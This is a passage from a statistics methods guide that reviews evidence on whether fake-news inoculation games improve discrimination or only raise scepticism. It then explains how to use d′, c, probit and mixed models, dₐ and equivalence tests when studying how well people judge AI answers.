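People leaned further toward "false" in all eight comparisons, and the shift was significant in all but item set B. Discrimination improved significantly in only three, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham give reasons to discount each one. In the first study of *Go Viral!*, the gain was tiny and the statistical evidence for it was weak. In the second, discrimination did not change right after the game. It improved a week later, on a test with different items, but so did that of people who had played Tetris. The third was the 2019 experiment, which had by far the most participants.

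### Obvious truths and obscure falsehoods

The two true items in the 2019 experiment were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. The media had reported both extensively, and participants rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before playing. The researchers had made up the false items, including one that a reader could plausibly have been unsure about, which said that a salary dispute would delay the next season of *Game of Thrones*. If the game taught only general doubt, it could still lower belief in the *Game of Thrones* story while hardly changing belief that Trump wanted a wall.

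Suppose that before the game people believe 70% of obscure true items and 40% of obscure false ones, and that afterwards they believe 60% and 30%. In both cases d′ is 0.78, and only the threshold has moved. Suppose instead that the true items are famous ones, which 95% of people believe before and after the game because they remember the news. If belief in the false items still falls from 40% to 30%, d′ rises from 1.90 to 2.17. The players have not become better at telling true from false, and d′ rises only because their greater doubt doesn't lower belief in the true items they remember.

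The other experiments support this explanation. In the 2020 experiment with 21 tweets, the true items were about as obscure as the false ones. One true item, for example, was that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Participants gave true items the top rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in 2019. The game did not significantly improve their discrimination.

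Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria each repeated the 21-tweet experiment, with 353 new participants in total. They raised the number of true tweets from 3 to 8, used 24 false ones, and planned from the start to analyse both kinds. Each team chose its own tweets and wording, so the result does not depend on one set of tweets.

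All four teams found that the game lowered belief in false tweets, but belief in true tweets fell almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for false ones. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, a difference that just reached significance, but the combined data showed no such difference. The game had no detectable effect on the area under the ROC curve, and the data favoured no effect over an effect by about eight to one. As in the reanalysis, players leaned further toward judging tweets false than people who had played Tetris.

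Whether the extra doubt does harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can be worse than believing a falsehood, and compare refusing an effective vaccine with believing that 5G towers cause COVID-19. Someone who thinks people are far too trusting on social media might welcome the doubt, but a general warning might produce it with less effort. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment in which such a warning lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

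### Two meta-analyses that disagree

In 2026, Simchon and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that inoculation improved discrimination without adding bias. They combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each experiment's effect together with the average effect. A preprint network meta-analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants found only a stricter threshold. This method also compares interventions indirectly, through conditions they share. The two collections are similar in size, so a lack of data in one of them does not obviously explain the disagreement. The experiments on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* show several ways such a disagreement can arise.

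The choice and weighting of studies can affect the result. The 2019 experiment supplied 13,564 of the roughly 17,400 participants in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, so an average weighted by number of participants would largely reflect that experiment's result, including any gain that came from its obviously true items. Weighting the experiments more equally, or including only those with comparable true and false items, would reduce that influence.

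Pooling can also reveal small gains that single experiments miss. In the table of eight comparisons, the area under the curve rose in seven and fell in none. The average rise was 0.02, while the five groups that played Tetris or did no training hardly changed on average. Starting from an area of 0.80, a rise of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.1 in d′. Most of these experiments were too small to detect such a gain reliably, so their lack of significant results does not rule it out. But the rise could also come from poorly matched items, and Graham and colleagues found no such rise with more true tweets.

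How researchers treat the rating scale can matter as much. Suppose the game lowers every rating by one point, so that a typical true item drops from 6 to 5 and a typical false one from 4 to 3. If ratings of 4 or more count as "true", only the verdict on the false item changes, and discrimination seems to improve. If the cut-off is 6, only the verdict on the true item changes, and discrimination seems to worsen. An ROC curve uses every cut-off, so it is less affected by this problem, though ratings already at either end of the scale still cannot go past it.

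Most of the Tetris players also became slightly more inclined to answer "false" when they rated the same items again. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore includes some of that general drift in the fake-news game's estimated effect on bias. Subtracting the change in a control group would make the estimate smaller, but in the experiments that had such a group, bias still shifted more among people who played the fake-news game.

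Running both statistical models on the same experiments, with the same cut-offs and control groups, would show which of these choices matters most. For now, there is much stronger evidence that *Bad News* makes people more doubtful than that it makes them more discerning, because the increase in doubt appeared in nearly every reanalysed experiment and in four independent replications. The more favourable meta-analysis makes it plausible that some forms of inoculation improve discrimination, but its average does not show that these two games do.

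### Training analysts to spot AI-generated images

Training can improve people's ability to tell real from fake without making them more doubtful overall. In a 2026 experiment, training intelligence analysts to recognise AI-generated images raised their d′ by 0.36, while c shifted only slightly and not significantly. For an unbiased judge who starts with a d′ of 1, this gain would raise accuracy on a balanced set from 69% to 75%. It is also several times the gain of about 0.1 that the fake-news games might have produced.

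The analysts' threshold may have moved even though the result for c was not significant, but under the bell-curve model a moved threshold alone would not explain the gain in d′.

The difference may come from what people learn to look for. Flaws in generated images, such as impossible shadows, are rare in real photographs, so learning to spot them helps people tell the two apart. True news stories also contain emotional language and attacks on opponents, so looking for these techniques can make true stories seem suspicious. If this explanation is right, people who check AI answers would gain more from learning to find particular errors, such as a citation that does not support its claim, than from learning that AI answers can be persuasive. The advantage might not last, since newer models may make different errors.

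### Matching correct and wrong answers

Tests of AI answers can closely resemble the 2019 news experiment. A model usually answers easy questions correctly and makes its mistakes on hard ones, so in a test set drawn from its ordinary output, many of the correct answers are obviously correct, while the wrong ones concern matters the judge is unsure about. A format that only makes people more doubtful would raise d′, because people would accept fewer of the wrong answers and their acceptance of most of the correct ones would not change.

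Someone who uses the model on just that mix of questions does benefit, because judges catch more errors and reject few correct answers. But the benefit would disappear on hard questions that the model gets right, which are often the ones where people most need its help. Researchers can check for this by showing some judges a correct answer to a question and other judges a wrong answer to the same question. Cai and colleagues used such pairs in their second set of images. When a set has no natural pairs, researchers can instead report results separately for easy and hard questions.

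The games are a less reliable guide to how large an effect a format might have. The researchers wrote many of the false news items themselves to match the techniques that the game teaches, whereas an AI model's ordinary mistakes are not designed to fit a lesson. Participants also rated most items from a short text that gave them little to examine. A judge of AI answers can often redo a calculation or open a source, so a format that makes people suspicious enough to do so could still improve their discrimination. The news experiments would not detect this benefit because they measured only how believable people found each item.

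## Designing and analysing a study that separates better checking from a moved threshold

To compare two formats fairly, a researcher needs the change in d′, the change in c, and the uncertainty of each. One probit regression estimates all four. It predicts the probability of a "yes" response by applying Φ, the standard normal distribution function, to a weighted sum of variables.

### One regression for both measures

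For one judge and one format, the model is

P(accept) = Φ(−c + d′x)

where x is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one. For correct answers this gives H = Φ(−c + d′/2), and for wrong ones F = Φ(−c − d′/2). Solving these two equations for d′ and c leads back to the formulas for calculating them by hand.

To compare formats, the researcher adds a variable g, which is −½ for the old format and +½ for the new one:

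P(accept) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x + b₂g + b₃xg)

Here b₁ is the average d′ and b₀ is minus the average c. The format term b₂ is minus the change in c, so a negative b₂ means judges became stricter. The interaction b₃ is the change in d′. In the earlier example, going from format A to format B gives b₂ = −0.59 and b₃ = 0, while going from A to C gives b₂ = −0.29 and b₃ = +0.59.

*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the preregistered plan for a meta-analysis, demonstrates the method with simulated data. In one simulated experiment, a control group accepted 252 of 500 true news items and 90 of 500 false ones. A group that received an intervention accepted 201 true items and 93 false ones, so the false items alone show almost no effect. Calculated by hand, d′ falls from 0.925 to 0.645 and c rises from 0.453 to 0.570. The regression gives the same changes,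 with p-values of 0.021 for d′ and 0.053 for c.

The ½ coding affects what the intercept and b₂ measure. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, which studies when people expect antibiotics, codes the two kinds of case as 0 and 1. Its intercept therefore gives the threshold's distance from the mean of the lower curve, which that paper also calls c. With 0 and 1 coding, b₂ would measure the change in z(F) alone. For the move from A to C, it would be −0.59 instead of −0.29, and the judges' increase in strictness would look about twice as large as it was.

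Ordinary linear regression on the same responses tests for a change in H − F rather than in d′. If d′ is 1.5 under both formats and c moves from 0 to −1, H − F falls from 55 percentage points to 36, and the regression wrongly indicates a loss of discrimination.

Belief bias is people's tendency to call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies of it with 993 participants. Overall, believable conclusions made people readier to accept an argument but did not change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect seemed to vary with reasoning ability. For three decades, psychologists had taken the interaction in linear models as evidence that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions.

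### Differences between judges and between answers

The regression so far treats all responses as independent. In reality, a suspicious judge rejects many answers, and a persuasive wrong answer fools many judges. A mixed model allows for this with random effects, which let each judge and each answer depart from the average:

P(accept) = Φ(b₀ + uⱼ + wᵢ + (b₁ + vⱼ)x + b₂g + b₃xg)

The terms uⱼ and vⱼ are how far judge j's threshold and d′ differ from the average, and wᵢ is how convincing answer i looks compared with other answers of its kind. The model should also let the effects of format on the threshold and d′ vary between judges if each judge uses both formats, and let the effect of format vary between answers if each answer appears in both.

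Adding up all judges' responses and calculating one d′ from the totals gives a figure that is too low. Take two judges who both have a d′ of 2. One has a c of −1 and accepts 98% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The other has a c of +1 and accepts 50% and 2%. Together they accept 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. If thresholds follow a bell curve across judges with a standard deviation of σ, then

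pooled d′ = d′/√(1 + σ²)

Pooling judges' responses can create a false difference between formats. Suppose every judge has a d′ of 1.5 under both formats. Under the old format, their thresholds are similar (standard deviation σ = 0.3). The new format makes some judges very suspicious and leaves others as they were, so the thresholds spread out (σ = 1). The pooled d′ falls from 1.44 to 1.06, although no judge got worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

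Leaving out random effects for answers makes results look too certain. Suppose a study uses 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, and the new format's effect on how convincing an answer looks varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.4. That variation alone gives the change in d′ a standard error of about 0.13. Adding answers would reduce this error, but recruiting more judges would not. The plan for the misinformation meta-analysis includes random effects for participants but not for news items, so its standard errors omit this source of error. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, another meta-analysis of judgements about headlines, allows for variation at several levels.

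Small data sets cannot support every random effect. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* always lets thresholds vary between people, but lets other effects vary only when the software gives no warning of a singular fit. A singular fit usually means that there are too few data to estimate the variation. In the simulated news experiment, where each person judged only ten items, the estimated correlation between people's readiness to accept items and their sensitivity was exactly 1, which is another common sign of this problem.

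A mixed model also gives d′ in different units. Its d′ is measured against the noise left after accounting for differences between answers, so it is larger than a d′ calculated from one judge's raw rates. Dividing the model's d′ by √(1 + the variance of w) makes the two comparable. If w has a standard deviation of 0.75, a d′ of 1.25 from the model corresponds to 1.0 from the raw rates.

### Rates of 0 or 1

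A judge who accepts all 20 correct answers has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each of the four outcomes:

corrected rate = (number accepted + 0.5) / (number judged + 1)

The corrected H is 20.5/21, or 97.6%, and its z is 1.98. Researchers should apply the correction to every judge, even those with no extreme rates, so that all scores come from the same formula.

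The correction pulls d′ toward 0, especially when judges see few answers. A perfect judge scores 2.8 with five answers of each kind, 4.0 with 20 and 5.2 with 100. Formats therefore need equal numbers of answers, or the format with more answers will seem better. If many judges have hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1, the answers are probably too easy or too few, and changing the test is better than correcting the scores. A mixed model needs no correction, because it estimates each judge's values partly from the other judges' responses.

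*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of individual scores. The 786 participants worked with teammates online and then judged whether each teammate was a person or an AI, making two judgements on average. The pooled d′ was 0.12, with a 95% interval that just included 0, and the mean individual d′ was −0.01. Yan and colleagues conclude that discrimination was poor throughout the sample. The pooled figure supports poor discrimination on average, but two judgements can't show whether a particular person is good at the task. With the log-linear correction, someone who judges one person and one AI can only score −1.35, 0 or +1.35.

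### How precise d′ and c are

An estimate of z(H) is less precise when the judge has seen few correct answers or when H is close to 0 or 1. If nᶜ is the number of correct answers, nʷ the number of wrong ones, and φ the height of the standard bell curve, the approximate standard errors are

SE(d′) = √[ H(1 − H)/(nᶜ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(nʷ φ(z(F))²) ]

SE(c) = ½ SE(d′)

Suppose a judge sees 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, and H is 0.8 and F is 0.3. The two terms under the root are 0.102 and 0.087, so d′ is 1.37 with a standard error of about 0.43, and c is −0.16 with a standard error of about 0.22. The 95% interval for d′ runs from about 0.5 to 2.2, which is too wide to distinguish a weak judge from a strong one.

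The mix of correct and wrong answers also affects precision. With 36 correct and 4 wrong answers, the standard error of d′ would rise to 0.70, because F would be estimated from only four judgements. The study of interactive explanations described earlier had the same problem with H, because each participant saw nine wrong solutions and only one correct one.

The standard error of c is half that of d′, so small studies are much better at detecting shifts in bias than changes in sensitivity. Suppose ten judges with these rates see 20 correct and 20 wrong answers in each of two formats. The study has an 87% chance of a significant result if c shifts by 0.3, but only a 34% chance if d′ changes by the same amount. Raising that 34% to 80% would take about 33 judges. These figures assume that the format affects every judge and answer equally, so a real study would need more judges.

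Because of how bias (c) and sensitivity (d′) are defined, a shift of 0.3 in c moves z(H) and z(F) by 0.3 each, but a change of 0.3 in d′ alone moves them by only 0.15 each, in opposite directions. A small study can therefore easily find a significant shift in bias but no significant change in sensitivity, even when both have changed by the same amount.

If a study publishes only one pair of rates for each format, readers can still use Gourevitch and Galanter's 1967 test to compare the two values of d′. The test divides the difference between them by its combined standard error. Mickes, Moreland and colleagues applied it to police lineups in *Missing the information needed to perform ROC analysis?* and found that it usually agreed with tests based on the whole ROC curve. However, the test uses pooled responses, so it ignores differences between judges.

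### Testing for no change

Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim that d′ stayed the same, because a non-significant change is not enough. Before collecting data, they choose the largest change that would be too small to matter, called the margin. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and the other to rule out a fall that large. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

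Suppose the equivalence margin is a change of 0.2 in d′. For an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1, gaining 0.2 would raise accuracy on a balanced set from 69% to 73%. If the true change is 0 and each judge sees 20 correct and 20 wrong answers per format, a study needs about 81 judges for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

In the JUPE experiment, the 95% interval for the change in d′ with a plain justification ran from −0.16 to +0.26. The 90% interval would reach about +0.22 and narrowly fail this test. The interval for persuasive arguments, −0.08 to +0.20, would pass. The evidence that discrimination did not change is therefore stronger for persuasive arguments than for plain justifications, although a margin chosen after the results are known gives only weak support for either claim.

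The margin can also come from a simulation. Before the temperature experiment, Cacioli simulated data with 20 parameter combinations to determine how much the area under the ROC curve might differ when only the threshold moved.

### When the two curves have different widths

The regression assumes that impressions of correct and wrong answers vary equally. Suppose instead that impressions of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while impressions of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. This could happen if some wrong answers are absurd and others look excellent. The table shows what happens as the judge lowers the threshold.

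| Threshold | H | F | d′ | A′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 16% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 37% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 63% | 1.17 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| −1.5 | 99% | 84% | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

If a new format only makes judges more trusting, lowering their threshold from 0.5 to −0.5, computed d′ still rises from 0.83 to 1.17. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the judges had also become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

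A larger study makes this mistake more likely. With 50 judges, and 20 correct and 20 wrong answers per format, a study would find a significant improvement about 95% of the time. Other researchers would easily replicate the result, because the error comes from the measure, not chance.

When impressions of correct answers vary more, the error reverses and strict judges seem better. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) give an example in which the same observer has a d′ of 1.33 with a strict threshold and 0.67 with a lenient one.

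The last column of the table, dₐ, does not change. It divides the distance between the means by a combined standard deviation, the root mean square of the two:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

Here s is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by the standard deviation for correct answers, or 1.5 in the example. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Cacioli's preprint defines s the same way but prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which would give 0.85 and 1.50 for the two middle rows of the table.

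### What confidence ratings add

Confidence ratings make it possible to estimate s, which a single pair of rates does not, because they give several points on the ROC curve. If both bell curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for these points gives a straight line with slope s, which would be 1 if the spreads were equal. In the example, moving from the second row of the table to the third raises z(H) by 1 and z(F) by 0.67, so the slope is 1.5.

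If the points from two formats lie on the same ROC curve, the new format has only changed the judges' threshold. If the new format's points lie on a higher curve, judges discriminate better with it.

For ratings, the regression becomes an ordinal probit model, with a threshold between each pair of adjacent ratings. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses this model to compare 200 students with and without dyslexia. The main effect of group measures the difference in thresholds, and the interaction between group and correct spelling measures the difference in discrimination. The basic model still assumes equal spreads for correct and wrong answers, so a researcher who doubts this has to add a parameter that lets them differ.

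It is unclear how often the spreads differ when people check AI answers. In memory experiments, the average slope is about 0.8. Miyoshi and colleagues analysed eleven data sets in which people looked for faint images, and found that impressions varied about one and a half times as much when an image was present. On average, d′ was 29% higher than the dₐ calculated from confidence. Part of that gap may be due to people's confidence carrying less information than the model predicts, which would also lower dₐ.

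Spreads may be equal when people judge arguments. An earlier experiment found unequal spreads in judgements of whether arguments were valid, but it pooled the data across people and arguments. When Trippas and colleagues allowed for differences between people and between arguments, the ROC curves were not systematically lopsided. They conclude that a probit model with random effects is adequate for such studies even without confidence ratings, and a separate forced-choice experiment supported their main findings. Checking an AI's reasoning is more like this task than like spotting a faint image, so equal spreads are a reasonable starting assumption for human judges. There is less reason to assume equal spreads for AI judges, because Cacioli found unequal spreads in every condition.

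In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) recommend dₐ for research on recognition memory, in which people judge whether they have seen an item before. They ran 1,962 simulations in which two conditions differed only in bias, repeating each 10,000 times. A sound measure should show a false difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time. With normal curves, dₐ stayed at about that rate whether or not the spreads were equal. Other measures, including d′ when the spreads differed, generally showed false differences more often as the number of participants grew.

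Their method estimates the slope for each participant in each condition, averages the two slopes, and calculates dₐ at the middle of the scale. It requires at least three usable points per condition. Using the typical slope of 0.8 for everyone did not work reliably, because slopes differ a lot between people.

The measure dₐ worked when Levi and colleagues simulated evidence that followed bell curves, but when they simulated all-or-nothing evidence, it too produced false differences. A judge who either finds an arithmetical slip or misses it may be closer to the all-or-nothing case, so researchers should publish the ROC points as well as dₐ.

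Researchers can also obtain several points by varying the base rate or the payoffs, or by recording response times and treating a quick acceptance as a confident one. Miyoshi and colleagues found that response times gave nearly the same dₐ as confidence ratings (1.36 compared with 1.43). Response times would be less reliable for AI answers, since a judge may accept an answer quickly just because it is short.

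### A′ and other shortcuts

Some researchers use A′ to avoid assuming bell curves. When H is at least as high as F, its formula is

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A′ is meant to estimate the area under the ROC curve from one pair of rates. Many curves pass through any one point, so a measure based on a single pair has to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. Macmillan and Creelman showed that A′ implies rectangular or logistic curves, depending on how high sensitivity is, although Pollack and Norman had introduced it as free of assumptions. In the example with unequal spreads, the true area stays at 0.71 while A′ ranges from 0.67 to 0.79.

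The area calculated from several points is better, but it still depends on the judges' thresholds. Researchers usually join the points with straight lines and add up the area underneath, which leaves out the area between the lines and the curve. The size of that gap depends on where the thresholds put the points. With a single point, the calculated area equals balanced accuracy. Levi and colleagues found that this method also produced false differences in many of their simulations.

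Rotello, Heit and Dubé warned in 2015 that repeated replication can make researchers less critical of a faulty measure. According to Levi and colleagues, Rotello's team described two fields in which researchers had pursued false findings for decades. Levi and colleagues reviewed 253 articles on recognition memory from 2018 to 2024 and still found nine different measures or methods in use.

If a study has only one pair of rates per format, d′ is still a better choice than H/F. In twelve lineup conditions that Mickes and colleagues compared, d′ accounted for 84% of the variation in the area under the ROC curve, while H/F accounted for 50%. They advise following the ROC curve when it disagrees with d′.

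### Designs that make the analysis easier

Every format needs both correct and wrong answers, preferably to the same questions. For example, a researcher can prepare a correct and a wrong answer to each of 80 questions and divide the questions into four sets of 20. Each judge sees correct answers in the old format for one set, correct answers in the new format for the second, wrong answers in the old format for the third, and wrong answers in the new format for the fourth. These assignments rotate across four groups of judges, so each judge sees every question once and every answer appears in both formats across the groups. If suspicion might carry over from one format to the next, a different group of judges can see each format, but the study will then need more judges.

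The share of wrong answers should be the same in each format, and the judges should know it. Otherwise, a format that attaches objections to every answer may lead judges to think more answers are wrong, which would move their thresholds. For a fixed number of answers, an equal split between correct and wrong answers gives the most precise d′ when judges accept wrong answers about as often as they reject correct ones. It does not show how judges behave when wrong answers are rare, so a study meant to predict everyday use needs a second session with a realistic share of wrong answers.

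Researchers can deliberately move the threshold by changing the payoffs. If a heavier penalty for accepting wrong answers leads judges using format A to accept correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as judges using format B, the experiment shows directly that B achieves nothing a penalty could not. This comparison doesn't require assuming bell curves or equal spreads. It does require extra sessions, and the penalty may have to be large because people often adjust too little to payoffs. With AI judges, researchers can vary how strict the instructions are, but they have to check that an instruction moves only the threshold.

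In a paired choice, as in debate, a general readiness to accept cannot affect the result, and unequal spreads matter much less. In the example with unequal spreads, the judge would pick the correct answer 71% of the time whatever the threshold for accepting a single answer. Researchers must still balance the order of the answers and convert the score before comparing it with a d′ from single answers. They also can't tell from paired choices whether a format makes people too trusting, which matters if users normally see one answer at a time. A study that has the resources for both should use paired choices to measure discrimination and single answers to measure bias.

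### What to report

Readers can check a claim that a format helps judges if the study reports:

- the number of correct and wrong answers per judge in each format, and how the researchers chose them
- what the judges knew about the share of wrong answers, along with their payoffs, instructions and time limits
- the counts of all four outcomes for each judge and format, with "unsure" responses listed separately
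- which kind of answer counts as the signal, and the formula for c
- the changes in d′ and c with their confidence intervals, and the margin for any claim that one of them did not change
- the random effects in the model and any correction for rates of 0 or 1
- the full distribution of confidence ratings for correct and for wrong answers, with the slope s
- the expected accuracy at the share of wrong answers likely in use

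The following table shows how to interpret changes in the two error rates if the study is precise enough to establish them. "No change" means that an equivalence test supports that conclusion.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | Better discrimination | Whether both formats used the same answers |
| More | More | Worse discrimination | Whether both formats used the same answers |
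| Fewer | More | A stricter threshold, possibly with a change in discrimination | The change in d′, and whether the ROC points lie on one curve |
| More | Fewer | A more lenient threshold, possibly with a change in discrimination | The change in d′, and whether the ROC points lie on one curve |
| Fewer | No change | Better discrimination, with c higher by half the rise in d′ | Whether the correct answers were too obvious for anyone to reject |
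| No change | Fewer | Better discrimination, with c lower by half the rise in d′ | Whether the wrong answers were too obvious for anyone to accept |
| More | No change | Worse discrimination, with c lower by half the fall in d′ | Whether the correct answers were too obvious for anyone to reject |
| No change | More | Worse discrimination, with c higher by half the fall in d′ | Whether the wrong answers were too obvious for anyone to accept |
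| No change | No change | No effect large enough to matter | Whether some judges improved while others got worse |
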